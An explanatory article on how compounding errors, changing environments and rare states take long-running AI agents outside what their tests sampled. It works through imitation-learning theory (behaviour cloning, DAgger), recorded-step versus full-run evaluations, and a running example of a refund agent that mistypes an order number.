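# How compounding errors and changing environments take long-running AI agents into states their tests never covered

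## What a long-running agent does and what a test of it samples

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or access to a company's payment system to carry out a job. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds before it reports back. Writing software is the most common use so far, and companies have also begun to give agents office work. Before release, developers usually test an agent on a set of sample tasks and count how many it completes.

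Long jobs make such a test harder to interpret. Each action changes what the agent meets next, so a small early mistake can lead to situations that were in neither its training nor its tests. The environment also changes as shops redesign their websites and software companies rename and rebuild the tools that agents call. An agent that passed its tests in March may be working by June on pages that did not exist when it was tested.

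Most agents still work alone only briefly. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median run of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds from starting on a request to stopping. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Use inside OpenAI is much heavier. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that on 11 June 2026 the median employee had the company's Codex agent working for 2.5 hours, while employees at the 99th percentile reached about 71 hours by running several agents at once. These totals combine many runs, so they do not give the length of any single one. Elsewhere, people mostly stay close by while their agents work. Agents running around the clock would raise Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use,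 but Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that this share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026 in data from the corporate-card company Ramp, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's Codex. The software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools with descriptions, a few facts about the working environment, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which either writes a final message to the user, ending the run, or requests a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt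 back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

Because the harness only adds to the end of the prompt, whatever the agent did and saw at step 5, right or wrong, is still part of its input at step 50. The exception comes when the text approaches the limit of the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, which can be enough to fill the window. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the full record with a shorter substitute that can lose details. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores the complete log of events outside the window because it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need.

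The agent also changes things outside its prompt. Its tool calls edit files, submit forms and move money, and those effects remain after its final message.

### A refund in about sixty steps

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived cracked. The job takes about 60 steps. The agent looks up the order and the returns policy on the shop's website, sends the money back to the customer's card with a payment tool, and records the refund in the shop's spreadsheet. The customer's order number is 48213, but at step 12 the agent types 48231 in a new row of the spreadsheet.

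That number belongs to another customer's order for a coffee grinder. At step 13 the agent looks up 48231 in the payment tool and finds a payment of £64, which it enters in the row at step 14. At step 15 it checks the delivery date on the website's page for order 48231, and the date falls within the returns period. At step 16 it marks the order "refund in progress".

No tool has returned an error, and each of the last four actions would have been sensible if the number had been right. But the mistake has put the agent in a state it would not otherwise have reached. Its history now contains the wrong number several times, with the right one further back in the customer's message. The shop's records have also changed. The spreadsheet has a false row and a stranger's order has a flag, and both will stay there until someone removes them. If the mistyped number had belonged to no order, the payment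 tool would have returned an error at step 13 and the run would have taken yet another course.

### Policy, state and state distribution

Researchers describe such runs in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by acting. The *history* at step t, written hₜ, is everything the agent has received and done so far. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a history into a next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as a function from histories to probabilities, so that π(a | h) is the chance of taking action a after history h. The chances matter because models usually pick their output partly at random. Two runs from the same starting point can go differently, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) stresses. That paper writes the growth of the history as

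hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ₊₁

where aₜ is the action, oₜ₊₁ is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ means joining onto the end. This is Bolin's growing prompt in symbols.

For a working agent, the policy is the model and the harness together. The harness controls what the model gets to read and what happens to its requests, and changing it can change the results considerably. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A harness can also become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up jobs early as it neared the limit of its context window, and added resets to the harness to prevent this. The next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

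The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including both the history and the condition of the environment. An agent sees only part of the environment. The refund agent sees web pages and tool outputs, but never the shop's whole database. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* therefore treats the history as the state, which is convenient for studying how consistently a model behaves but too narrow when the environment may change. Two refund runs can have identical histories up to step 12, take the same action at step 13, and get different results because the payment tool was updated in between.

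A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps a task takes. The refund has a horizon of about 60, counting each action as one step. (Work on training sometimes counts each token, or fragment of a word, as an action, which would give the same refund a horizon of thousands.) Chen and colleagues distinguish the horizon, which is a property of the task, from the size of the context window, which is a property of the model. A model with a short window can get through a long task if its harness summarises heavily, though the summaries may leave out information.

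The research organisation METR uses "horizon" in a second, widely quoted sense. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model should succeed half the time. The figure describes task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. On tasks it completes, it is typically several times faster than a person.

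The remaining term is the *state distribution*, which records how often each kind of state comes up when a given policy runs in a given environment. Imagine running the refund agent ten thousand times and writing down every state it passes through. The state distribution gives the share of that list that each state takes up. Some small share of it will consist of states with a wrong order number in the spreadsheet. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write dᵗ_π for the distribution of states at step t when the policy π has chosen all the earlier actions, and average over the steps:

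d_π = (1/T) (d¹_π + d²_π + … + dᵀ_π)

If every action has some expected cost between 0 and 1, the expected cost of a whole run is then

J(π) = T × (average cost of π's actions over states drawn from d_π)

An average cost of 0.01 per step comes to 0.6 over a 60-step refund. The policy enters this formula twice, because it determines both how well the agent acts in each state and which states the agent has to act in.

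### Why an agent differs from a classifier

A spam filter has only the first of those problems. It labels one message at a time, and mislabeling one doesn't change the next. Spammers do adapt to filters, but over weeks rather than from one message to the next. The messages are therefore approximately independent draws from a single source, which statisticians call i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), so the error rate on a few thousand new messages is a fair estimate of the error rate on the next few thousand.

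What the refund agent reads at step 13 depends on what it typed at step 12, so its inputs are not independent. Ross and colleagues begin by noting that the i.i.d. assumption behind most of statistical learning fails once a learner's own predictions affect its later inputs. They also conclude that when the system around the policy is complex and not fully known, nobody can calculate d_π, and the only way to learn about it is to run the policy and record which states it reaches.

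### What a test samples

A test of an agent runs it on a set of tasks a limited number of times. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls each attempt at a task a trial and recommends several trials per task because results vary from run to run. It also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness working together. METR uses more than a hundred tasks and starts six independent runs on each, about a thousand runs in all, with a limit on tokens and time. Results can vary considerably between runs. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on the older model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

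An evaluation samples a finite number of trajectories from one policy in one environment on one date. If the model or the harness changes, the sample no longer describes the policy in use. A state that occurs once in many thousands of runs will probably not be in the sample.

Even when a test reaches a state, its result reflects that state only if the grading checks for it. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent checks, among other things, that the ticket is resolved, that a refund has the status "processed", that the amount is no more than 100, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation. None of those checks covers the order number, so a £64 refund on order 48231 could pass them all. The sketch is only an illustration, and a developer could easily add such a check, but would have to think of it.

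Data are *on-policy* if they come from running the policy being trained or tested, and *off-policy* if they come from another one, such as an expert or an older version of the agent. A test of the finished agent is on-policy if the same model and harness are then deployed. Training data are often off-policy. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual practice in reinforcement learning for language models, where developers sample trajectories from one policy, μ, while adjusting a different one, π, and then have to correct for the mismatch. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions in the states the expert visited, so all its data come from the expert's runs. DAgger instead lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches.

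The shop could make the same kind of mistake in testing. It might take a thousand moments from refunds that its best clerks handled, ask the agent for the next action at each, and find that 99% of the answers are right. That figure measures the agent's accuracy only in the clerks' states. If the clerks never put a wrong order number in the spreadsheet, the test can't show what the agent does after entering one. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* for such a difference between the states used for training or testing and the states met in use.

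For a long-running agent, covariate shift can come from the agent's own mistakes or from changes in its surroundings. At step 12, the website, the payment tool and the spreadsheet were all the same as in testing, but one wrong pair of digits took the run off the tested path. When the surroundings change, even an agent that makes no mistakes meets states that no test contained. On-policy testing doesn't protect against this, because last month's runs of the same agent took place on last month's website. The two causes can also occur together. If the shop redesigns its order page and puts the customer's previous order above the current one, the agent may copy the wrong number more often than it did in testing, and then carry that number through pages it has never worked on before.

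## The imitation-learning result on errors that grow with task length

A policy that picks the right action in 99% of the states an expert visits can do far worse when it acts on its own. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University anticipated this problem in the late 1980s, when they trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. Pomerleau noted in *ALVINN* that a network learning from a human driver needs examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

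A later version, which Pomerleau describes in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from about five minutes of a person's driving. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the van heading for the verge. Software therefore turned each image into 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. The network then drove at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. This worked because simple geometry was enough to calculate both the view from the wrong position and the right response to it. There is no similarly simple way to turn a clerk's record of a good refund into realistic records of refunds gone wrong.

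### How one slip can cost the rest of the run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much a cloned policy can lose this way. Let π* be the expert and π the clone, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then over a task of T steps

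J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

The argument is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Until the clone first departs from the expert's choices, it is in states the expert would also have reached. Its chance of first departing at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate at step t of the expert's runs. After that, nothing in the training data describes where the clone is, so each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps might cost the full 1. Adding up over the steps gives

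extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = εT²

because the εₜ average to ε and so sum to Tε. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle expression comes to about half of εT². Only a clone that makes its mistakes early can lose the full amount.

In the worst case, a single slip leaves the learner lost until the end. Suppose the clone slips with probability ε at each step while it is on course. It is still on course after t steps with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the expected number of bad steps is

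T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 this is about 37. If the learner corrected every slip at once, it would be about 1. The same calculation for other lengths, still with ε = 0.01, gives these expected numbers of bad steps:

| Steps in the task (T) | Every slip corrected at once | Lost from the first slip onward | The bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
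| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |

For a learner that cannot recover from mistakes, doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the expected number of bad steps, while doubling it from 100 to 200 only triples it. Growth slows because most runs have already gone wrong by step 100, and a run can't have more bad steps than it has steps. The bound is uninformative at 100 steps, since it allows every step to be bad. It is informative only while εT, the error rate per step times the number of steps, is below 1. An agent making several hundred tool calls would therefore need an error rate well below one in several hundred.

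At 100 steps, about 63% of runs contain at least one slip, whether or not the learner can correct it. The difference between 1 bad step and 37 comes entirely from what happens after a slip, which the clone's accuracy in the expert's states doesn't measure.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects the missing information as follows:

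1. The expert performs the task several times, and the learner trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the program records every state it reaches.
3. For each of those states, the expert gives the action it would have taken.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, the program keeps the policy that does best in validation.

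In the early rounds, the expert may also control some of the steps, and its share shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. Without this help, a poor early policy spends much of its time in states that a better policy will never visit.

Keeping all the old data matters for the guarantee. Retraining on everything is a form of what learning theorists call a no-regret method: averaged over the rounds, the learner's error approaches that of the best single policy anyone could have picked afterwards. If ε_N is that best policy's average error over all the states collected, then after enough rounds (roughly uT of them) at least one of the learned policies satisfies

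J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

The quantity u, which measures recoverability, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with a run in which the expert takes every step, then lets the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner takes all T steps. Each step given to the learner adds at most u times the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at that step, so all T steps add at most uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in its own states.

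When an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and does not grow with T, so the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When nobody can repair a mistake, u can be as large as T and the bound is again εT², so DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

In the refund job, a clerk who took over at step 13 could correct the mistyped order number in a step or two, but one who took over after the £64 had gone to the wrong customer might be unable to get it back. Since u is the largest such cost anywhere in the task, a single payment step can make u large even if the other 59 steps are harmless.

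Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a linear controller learned to steer from a 25-by-19-pixel image by copying a human player. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Each training round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples. With plain cloning, extra laps brought no improvement, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and none included a recovery from a mistake. With SMILe, an earlier iterative method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

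In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of the screen. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and each round of training added 5,000 examples. DAgger did best when the expert's share of control halved every round, travelling an average of 3,030 units per stage. When the learner had full control from the second round on, the average was 2,980. The cloned controller stopped improving after the early rounds, and Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of getting unstuck.

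The gain was much smaller in a third test, on reading handwritten words letter by letter. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% right. Also giving it the previous letter, with the correct one supplied during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger reached 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, since the image of the next letter stays the same, so an error has less effect on later predictions. A language-model agent is closer to the kart, because its actions change both its own history and the environment it reads.

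### When copying good runs is enough

For more than a decade, these results were the standard argument against plain cloning. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate ε as given and asked how much performance a clone could lose as a result. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) revised the argument by instead fixing n, the number of complete expert runs the clone learns from. They found that under certain conditions, the performance lost does not depend on the length of the task.

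Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the theorem. The learner has a set Π of candidate policies and picks the one with the smallest *log loss*, which is the sum, over all the demonstrated steps, of −log π(expert's action | state). Language models ordinarily train on a loss of this kind. Summing the logarithms along a run gives the log-probability of the expert's entire sequence of choices, so the learner is in effect fitting whole runs. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability 1 − δ the clone's extra cost is at most of order

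R × log(|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total that can be at stake in one run. The reasoning is that after n demonstrations the chance of the clone departing from the expert *anywhere* in a run is of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, and one departure can't cost more than R.

For a job that either succeeds or fails, R is 1 whatever the job's length. On Ross and Bagnell's scale, where each step can add 1 to the total loss, R equals T, so the penalty grows with T rather than T². The older theorem is still correct, and a departure becomes more likely if ε stays at 1% while tasks get longer. But a demonstration of a 200-step refund contains twice as many examples as one of a 100-step refund, and under the newer theorem's conditions the clone can use them to lower its error rate per step.

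Those conditions are fairly demanding. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly (*realizability*). The set of candidates must not grow with the length of the task, as it would if the learner trained a separate policy for each step. The demonstrations must come from the expert whose performance the learner is meant to match, without added errors. The expert may pick its actions partly at random, but the guarantee then improves more slowly with n.

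When these conditions hold, no online method, including DAgger, can guarantee better results than cloning across all such problems. Online methods may still do better on particular tasks, such as those where recovery is easy. They can also do better when the conditions fail, and two later papers show how.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested imitation without realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the expert. The expert had access to the simulator's full internal state, but the simulated walkers trained to copy it had only the three latest observations. As task length increased from 50 to 450 steps, cloning got markedly worse, and DAgger less so. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks where realizability held. Song and colleagues suggest that errors may compound more because of the mismatch between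 learner and expert than because of a shortage of demonstrations. The Mario experiment fits this explanation, since its planner also had access to information the learner lacked.

Sriraman and colleagues studied an expert that takes a bad action with probability η at each step. The learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without those mistakes. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs for a task of T steps grows with the factor (1 − η)⁻ᵀ. For 100 steps, this factor is about 170 at 5% noise and about 38,000 at 10%. If the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in the states the learner reaches, the number of runs needed grows only as a power of T.

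In the experiment, small language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, after which it wrote random tokens. Models trained by cloning learned nothing from more than a million interactions with this teacher. Neither did models trained by the usual forms of on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores text that the student has written. Students reached perfect accuracy with a variant in which they always wrote their most probable token, as they would in use. So training the student on its own states was not enough, because how it produced them also mattered.

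### How far the theory fits language-model agents

The argument for quadratic growth applies only when the learner copies an expert, the environment stays the same, and the learner cannot undo its mistakes. The learner must also get no later practice of its own and know nothing beyond the expert's demonstrations. Only some of these conditions hold for agents built on language models.

Many agents start out by copying an expert, usually a stronger model. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) apply the theory directly to such agents, treating the interaction history as the state, a teacher model as the expert, and fine-tuning on the teacher's runs as behaviour cloning. They then adapt DAgger to programming agents. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains web agents on a teacher's runs, also cites the εT² argument as the weakness of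 cloning. The argument's premise holds for agents like these, and the way around the quadratic growth that Foster and colleagues found may not apply. The student is often smaller than the teacher and may be unable to match it, and the teacher makes mistakes too. Even a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low ε. In the cloning that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* uses by default, the loss gives a token of unnecessary reasoning the same weight as a token of the agent's action.

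The imitation-learning result applies less closely to the rest of a model's training. Pretraining on human text is a kind of imitation, but the text comes from millions of writers, few of whom were doing the agent's kind of task, such as processing refunds. Once an agent finds better methods than its teacher's, disagreement with the teacher is no longer a good measure of error.

The proof assumes a fixed environment, which is false for any agent that stays in use long enough. It depends on the clone seeing only the expert's states until its first mistake. After the shop redesigns its order page, the agent may meet an unfamiliar state at step 1 without having made a mistake. The old value of ε doesn't apply to that page, and neither does a guarantee based on n demonstrations from the old site. The bound is too optimistic when the environment changes, because it has no term for changes the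 agent didn't cause.

Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A programming agent can usually restore a file from version control with one command, and the refund agent can delete a bad row. A payment or an email to a customer is harder to take back. Even a corrected mistake stays in the agent's history, where it may make further errors more likely. Also, u describes what an expert could repair, but an agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't repair it, however easy that would be.

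Today's agents differ most clearly from the kart in their later practice. Developers commonly follow cloning with reinforcement learning, in which the agent works through tasks by itself and receives a reward when it succeeds. It then trains on states its own actions led to, including some that followed its mistakes. This removes much of the mismatch behind the theorem, but only for states that come up reasonably often in the training environment. As Li and colleagues point out, the agent also typically receives a single reward for an entire run, so it gets little information about which step went wrong.

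Another weakness of practising steps separately is that a low error rate on the steps doesn't guarantee any success at the whole task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model practises inserting each of the numbers 1 to T into a list as a separate exercise. If it learns every insertion except the last, its error rate on the exercises is 1/T (1% when T = 100), but it fails every time it tries to insert all T numbers.

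The assumption that training teaches the learner nothing about states outside the expert's path was nearly true of the Mario controller, which was trained only on the planner's jumps. It fits a language model poorly, because pretraining text includes bug reports, corrections and advice on fixing spreadsheet errors. The model probably retains some competence after a mistake, though less than in familiar situations.

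Robotics offers indirect support for the idea that broad experience limits the damage from compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot carries out before it consults its policy again. If compounding errors are severe, a robot should do better by carrying out more actions per decision. With only 100 demonstrations, even a policy cloned from a simple, consistent expert did best when it carried out four actions at a time. With more data, compounding errors no longer significantly affected the best number of actions. However, robots differ from language models, and adding demonstrations of one task is not the same as pretraining on text.

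For a well-trained agent in a familiar environment, then, εT² is a poor forecast of the average run, but it is still a good guide to mistakes the agent cannot recover from. Suppose an agent slips on 1% of steps, corrects nine out of ten slips at once, and never recovers from the tenth. Over 100 steps, about 90% of runs stay on course, with about one bad step each. The other 10% go off course and stay there for about 50 steps on average. Across all runs, the agent spends an average of about 5 steps off course. If the task doubles to 200 steps, that average rises to about 19, close to the fourfold increase the quadratic rule predicts.

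These numbers are invented, but the split between good and ruined runs resembles the pattern in *The Horizon Gap*, the survey of research on long-running agents. The survey concludes that a model in which independent errors add up step by step is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. In the work it covers, runs tended to either end well or derail completely, and nobody can yet reliably predict what shifts a run from one outcome to the other.

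## When test runs fail to represent deployment runs

Many tests of agents share the weakness of behaviour cloning. Like the shop's check on moments from its best clerks' refunds, they give the agent an expert's recorded history at each step and compare its next action with the expert's. The next question again comes from the recording, whatever the agent answered, so such a recorded-step test estimates only ε, the error rate in the expert's states. In a full-run test, the agent works from start to finish on its own history. (Papers also call recorded-step tests offline, open-loop or teacher-forced, and full-run tests online or closed-loop.)

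### Recorded steps compared with full runs

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, applied both kinds of test to customer-support agents, whose work resembles the refund job. They fine-tuned four small open models on simulated support conversations and tested them on 84 others. When the models received the correct history before each decision, fine-tuning raised their average success rate per decision from 28.5% to 47.7%. When they had to continue from their own earlier outputs, the best model completed 8 of the 77 workflows that needed tools, and two completed none. When success also required a language model to judge that the customer's goal was met, no model passed any of the 77.

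Arithmetic explains part of this gap. Most of the decisions were text replies, and even with a correct history, the best model's tool calls matched the reference exactly only 18% of the time. The workflows averaged about two tool calls each. If every attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, a two-call workflow would succeed about 3% of the time on first attempts, or about 20% with the two retries that the test allowed. The best model's 10% lies between these figures. The study gives good evidence that step scores predict success on whole jobs poorly, but it can't separate the effect of the models' own faulty histories from weakness at calling tools. The full-run test also required the exact reference calls, so it may have failed some workflows that a customer would have accepted.

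An older paper, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024), tested four agents on live websites, using 90 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. One agent used FLAN-T5-XL, a small model fine-tuned on such recordings. The others used GPT-4 or its image-reading version, GPT-4V, without fine-tuning. During the live runs, a person watched for harmful actions and decided whether each task was complete. The researchers updated tasks with expired dates and replaced those that website changes had made impossible.

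| Agent | Recorded steps right, across three test sets | Tasks with every recorded step right | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 39–54% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 27–32% | 1.1% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V | 32–40% | 3.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person finding the button it described | 62–65% | 13.3% | 51.1% |

FLAN-T5-XL, in effect a behaviour clone, scored higher than GPT-4V on recorded steps in all three test sets but completed less than a quarter as many tasks live. It also completed fewer live tasks than text-only GPT-4, but that gap is less certain because it is only 4 tasks out of 90: FLAN-T5-XL completed 8 (8.9%) and GPT-4 completed 12 (13.3%).

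All four agents completed more tasks live than the recordings would suggest, because a web task usually has several good solutions and the recording contains only one. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) similarly criticizes early tests for phone agents, which gave no credit for other valid solutions or for recovering from a mistake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore treats the share of tasks with every recorded step right as a lower bound on true success. This reasoning works for an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, because if it agrees with the expert at every step, a live run will repeat the recording. The reasoning fails if the website has changed since the recording, or if the agent's own history differs from the recorded one in ways that affect its choices.

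A recorded-step test can therefore score an agent too high when a small error would have ruined the rest of the run, and too low when the agent had a different but equally good plan. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and they vary between agents, so the test can even rank agents in the wrong order.

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *UI-S1* that phone agents with similar scores on recorded steps can differ widely on live tasks. AgentCPM-GUI-8B got 69.2% of recorded steps right but completed only 16.4% of 116 live tasks, while UI-S1-7B, which they trained, got 68.2% of steps right and completed 34.0% of the tasks. Across the models they compared, the recorded-step score explained 47% of the variation in live success. They then changed the test so that each model kept its own earlier outputs in its history and the run ended at the first mismatch. Using the same collection of recordings,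 the new score explained 93%. Ending at the first mismatch probably accounts for some of the closer match with live success, which also depends on getting many steps right in a row. The new test still never shows a model a screen off the recorded path, so it can't measure recovery from errors.

Researchers working on self-driving cars ran into this problem earlier. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reported that a network with very low prediction error on recorded drives could be catastrophically bad at driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for newer systems. Among seven systems, the distance between the predicted and recorded paths had no statistically significant relation to driving scores in simulation, and the system with the smallest distance had the second-lowest score. Another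 test on recorded drives checks whether a car following the predicted path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. Its ranking of eight systems closely matched their ranking in simulation (a rank correlation of 0.90).

These samples are small, but they suggest a way to improve recorded-step tests, which remain cheap, repeatable and safe. The shop could check whether the order number the agent types belongs to the customer, rather than whether the agent's text matches the clerk's. The shop still wouldn't learn what the agent does after typing the wrong number.

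### What a full run can still leave out

If the shop lets the finished agent process refunds in a copy of its systems, the agent will mistype order numbers as often as it does in use, and will then carry on from those mistakes. Test runs will fail as often, on average, as deployed runs if the policy, the environment, the mix of tasks and the length of the runs are the same, however badly errors compound. The agent's own errors therefore don't by themselves make a full-run test unrepresentative, but a difference in any of those conditions can.

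Deployed runs may be longer than test runs. Suppose each test run covers one refund and ends after about 60 steps, but in deployment the shop leaves the agent to work through 40 refunds in a single session of 2,400 steps. No number of 60-step test runs will reach the states that arise only after step 60, which may include every state after the first compaction of the agent's history.

The test environment may differ from the real one. A copy of a payment system may never time out, and a simulated customer may always reply. Even a perfect copy becomes outdated when the shop changes the original system.

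The mix of tasks may also change. Say the agent completes 98% of simple refunds and 60% of disputed ones. If a tenth of the test cases are disputes, it completes 94% of the test cases. After Christmas, when disputes might make up 40% of requests, the same agent would complete 83%. This is the easiest difference to correct for, because a shop that recorded results separately for each type of request can reweight them to match the new mix, though it can't do this for a type it never tested.

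Test runs can also miss the effects of state that persists between runs. The shop's testers start every run with a clean spreadsheet, but in deployment each run starts with whatever earlier runs left in it. If one refund in a thousand leaves a false row and nobody removes it, there is a 63% chance of at least one false row after 1,000 refunds, and after 100,000 there will be about 100. The agent may then mistake a row it wrote months earlier for a clerk's. Runs in the tenth month of a deployment can therefore differ from runs in the first even if the model, the website and the customers stay the same.

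Finally, a test may miss states simply because they are rare. This can happen when every other condition is identical.

### How far a slightly different environment can move the results

For differences in the environment, there is a limit on how misleading a test can be. Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ in the test and q(τ) its probability in deployment. A standard measure of the difference, the *total variation distance*, is

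D = 1 − Σ_τ min(p(τ), q(τ))

The sum is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no trajectory can occur in both. D is also the largest possible difference between an event's probability in testing and its probability in deployment. For example, if 5% of test runs fail, at most 5% + D of deployed runs can fail.

Suppose that after any given history and action, the two environments respond differently with probability at most δ. (More exactly, the total variation distance between their next responses is at most δ.) If the policy and the starting conditions are the same, then over T steps

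D ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a bound of this form for the distribution of states after a given number of steps, and the same reasoning covers whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The policy is the same in both environments, so the probabilities of the agent's choices are too. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining overlap is kept at each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵀ remains after T steps.

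With δ = 0.01 and T = 100 steps, the distributions of test runs and deployment runs can differ by up to 63%. For a 60-step refund, the limit is 45%, so an agent that passed 95% of its tests might complete only 50% of refunds in deployment. With δ = 0.001, the limit for the same refund falls to about 6%.

Lobel and Parr also show that the worst case can happen. In their example, the original environment has a good state and a bad state, and an agent that starts in either one stays there. The altered environment adds a chance δ per step of moving from the good state to the bad one. The overlap after t steps is then exactly (1 − δ)ᵗ. The refund agent would be in this position if the live payment system had a 1% chance per step of logging it out and the agent couldn't log back in.

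Most differences do less damage. If the live website occasionally shows a cookie notice and the agent closes it, the notice stays in the history and the trajectory differs from then on, but the customer still gets the refund. D counts this as a full difference, so the bound is only an upper limit on the test result's error. The actual error depends on how the agent handles the altered responses.

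The bound is also useful only when deployment runs differ from the tests occasionally. If a shop redesigns its order page, the new page appears in every run, so δ is 1 at that step and the bound allows any failure rate. To find out how the agent handles the new page, the shop has to test the agent on that page.

### Rare states and clean test records

*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) describes a way of comparing agents on shared recordings and notes two limitations. The recordings don't match the distribution of states each agent would reach on its own, and there are only finitely many of them. Letting the agent run freely removes the mismatch, but the number of runs is still limited.

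If a state occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent test runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one refund in a thousand is for an order paid for partly with a gift card, and the agent wrongly returns the full amount to the card. A test of 300 refunds has a 74% chance of including no such order. About 100 of every 100,000 refunds in deployment will be for such orders.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication,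 for samples of more than 30 patients.

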